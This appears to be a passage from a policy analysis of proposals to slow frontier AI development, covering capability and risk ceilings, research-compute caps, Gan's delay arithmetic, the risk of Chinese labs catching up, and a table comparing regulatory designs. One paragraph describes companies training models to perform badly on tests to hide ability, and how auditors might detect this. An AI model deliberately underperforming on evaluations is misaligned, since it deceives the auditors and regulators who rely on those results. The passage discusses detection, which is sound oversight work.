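A limit on what a model can do covers every input. A lab that reaches the limit through better algorithms has to stop, just as it would if it had used more chips. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests letting companies use an AI system for AI research only if it scores below a certain level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, including models a company uses only internally.

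A company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on research tasks, which would reveal hidden ability, and by having AI systems look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the company's research. Keeping some of the tests private would help too.

Regulators could also limit risk directly. In another of the project's proposals, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that risk to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. A company could then advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. One percent is still a very high risk, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion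 chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Such estimates depend on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers a compute limit safer in this respect because it applies equally to every frontier company and makes corruption easier to spot. The project originally called a well-run risk ceiling ideal, but Lifland now prefers caps on research compute to capability thresholds. Lifland still supports a power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge risks to the public.

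Gan shows that if a regulator fixes how much compute goes to research, it knows roughly how long the delay will be but not how much safer AI will become. If it fixes the level of risk instead, it doesn't know how long the delay will be. Slowing down also means spending more months with the current models, which may be dangerous, so the extra time helps only if safety researchers use it well.

In Gan's example, development would take 18 months at full speed, and a regulator can accept a delay of up to 12 months, for a total of 30. The final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the risk ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That would take at least 17 months even if the lab did nothing else. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan fitted these figures to the AI Futures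 Project's judgements because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

### Rivals outside the rule

A country that limits its own labs may lose its lead to others. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese labs would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. That is longer than the current gap because Chinese labs learn from American models and methods. Scher and colleagues estimate around six months. Parrack replies that America's ninefold advantage in computing power matters more than a lead of a few months. The United States could also speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

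By these estimates, American rules alone could create a delay of about a year at most before the United States had to relax them or lose its lead. A longer delay would need an agreement that also bound Chinese labs.

Of the limits on inputs, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues leaves the least room for substitution, followed by caps on research compute. The table shows which inputs each design leaves unrestricted.

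| Design | Large training runs | Experiments | AI systems doing research | Data written by people | Human researchers | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | Limited | Free below the cap | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Waiting period | Free | Free | New models delayed | Free | Free | Free |
| Dean and Larsen's research-compute cap | Limited | Limited | Limited | Free | Free | Free |
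| Calero's cap, tax and limit on single runs | Limited and taxed | Limited and taxed | Limited and taxed | Free | Free | Free, or taxed if AI replaces workers |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Banned above 10^24 operations | Limited | Limited | Free | Limited | Free with existing models |
| Limit on capability or risk | Free up to the limit | Free up to the limit | Free up to the limit | Free up to the limit | Free up to the limit | Free up to the limit |
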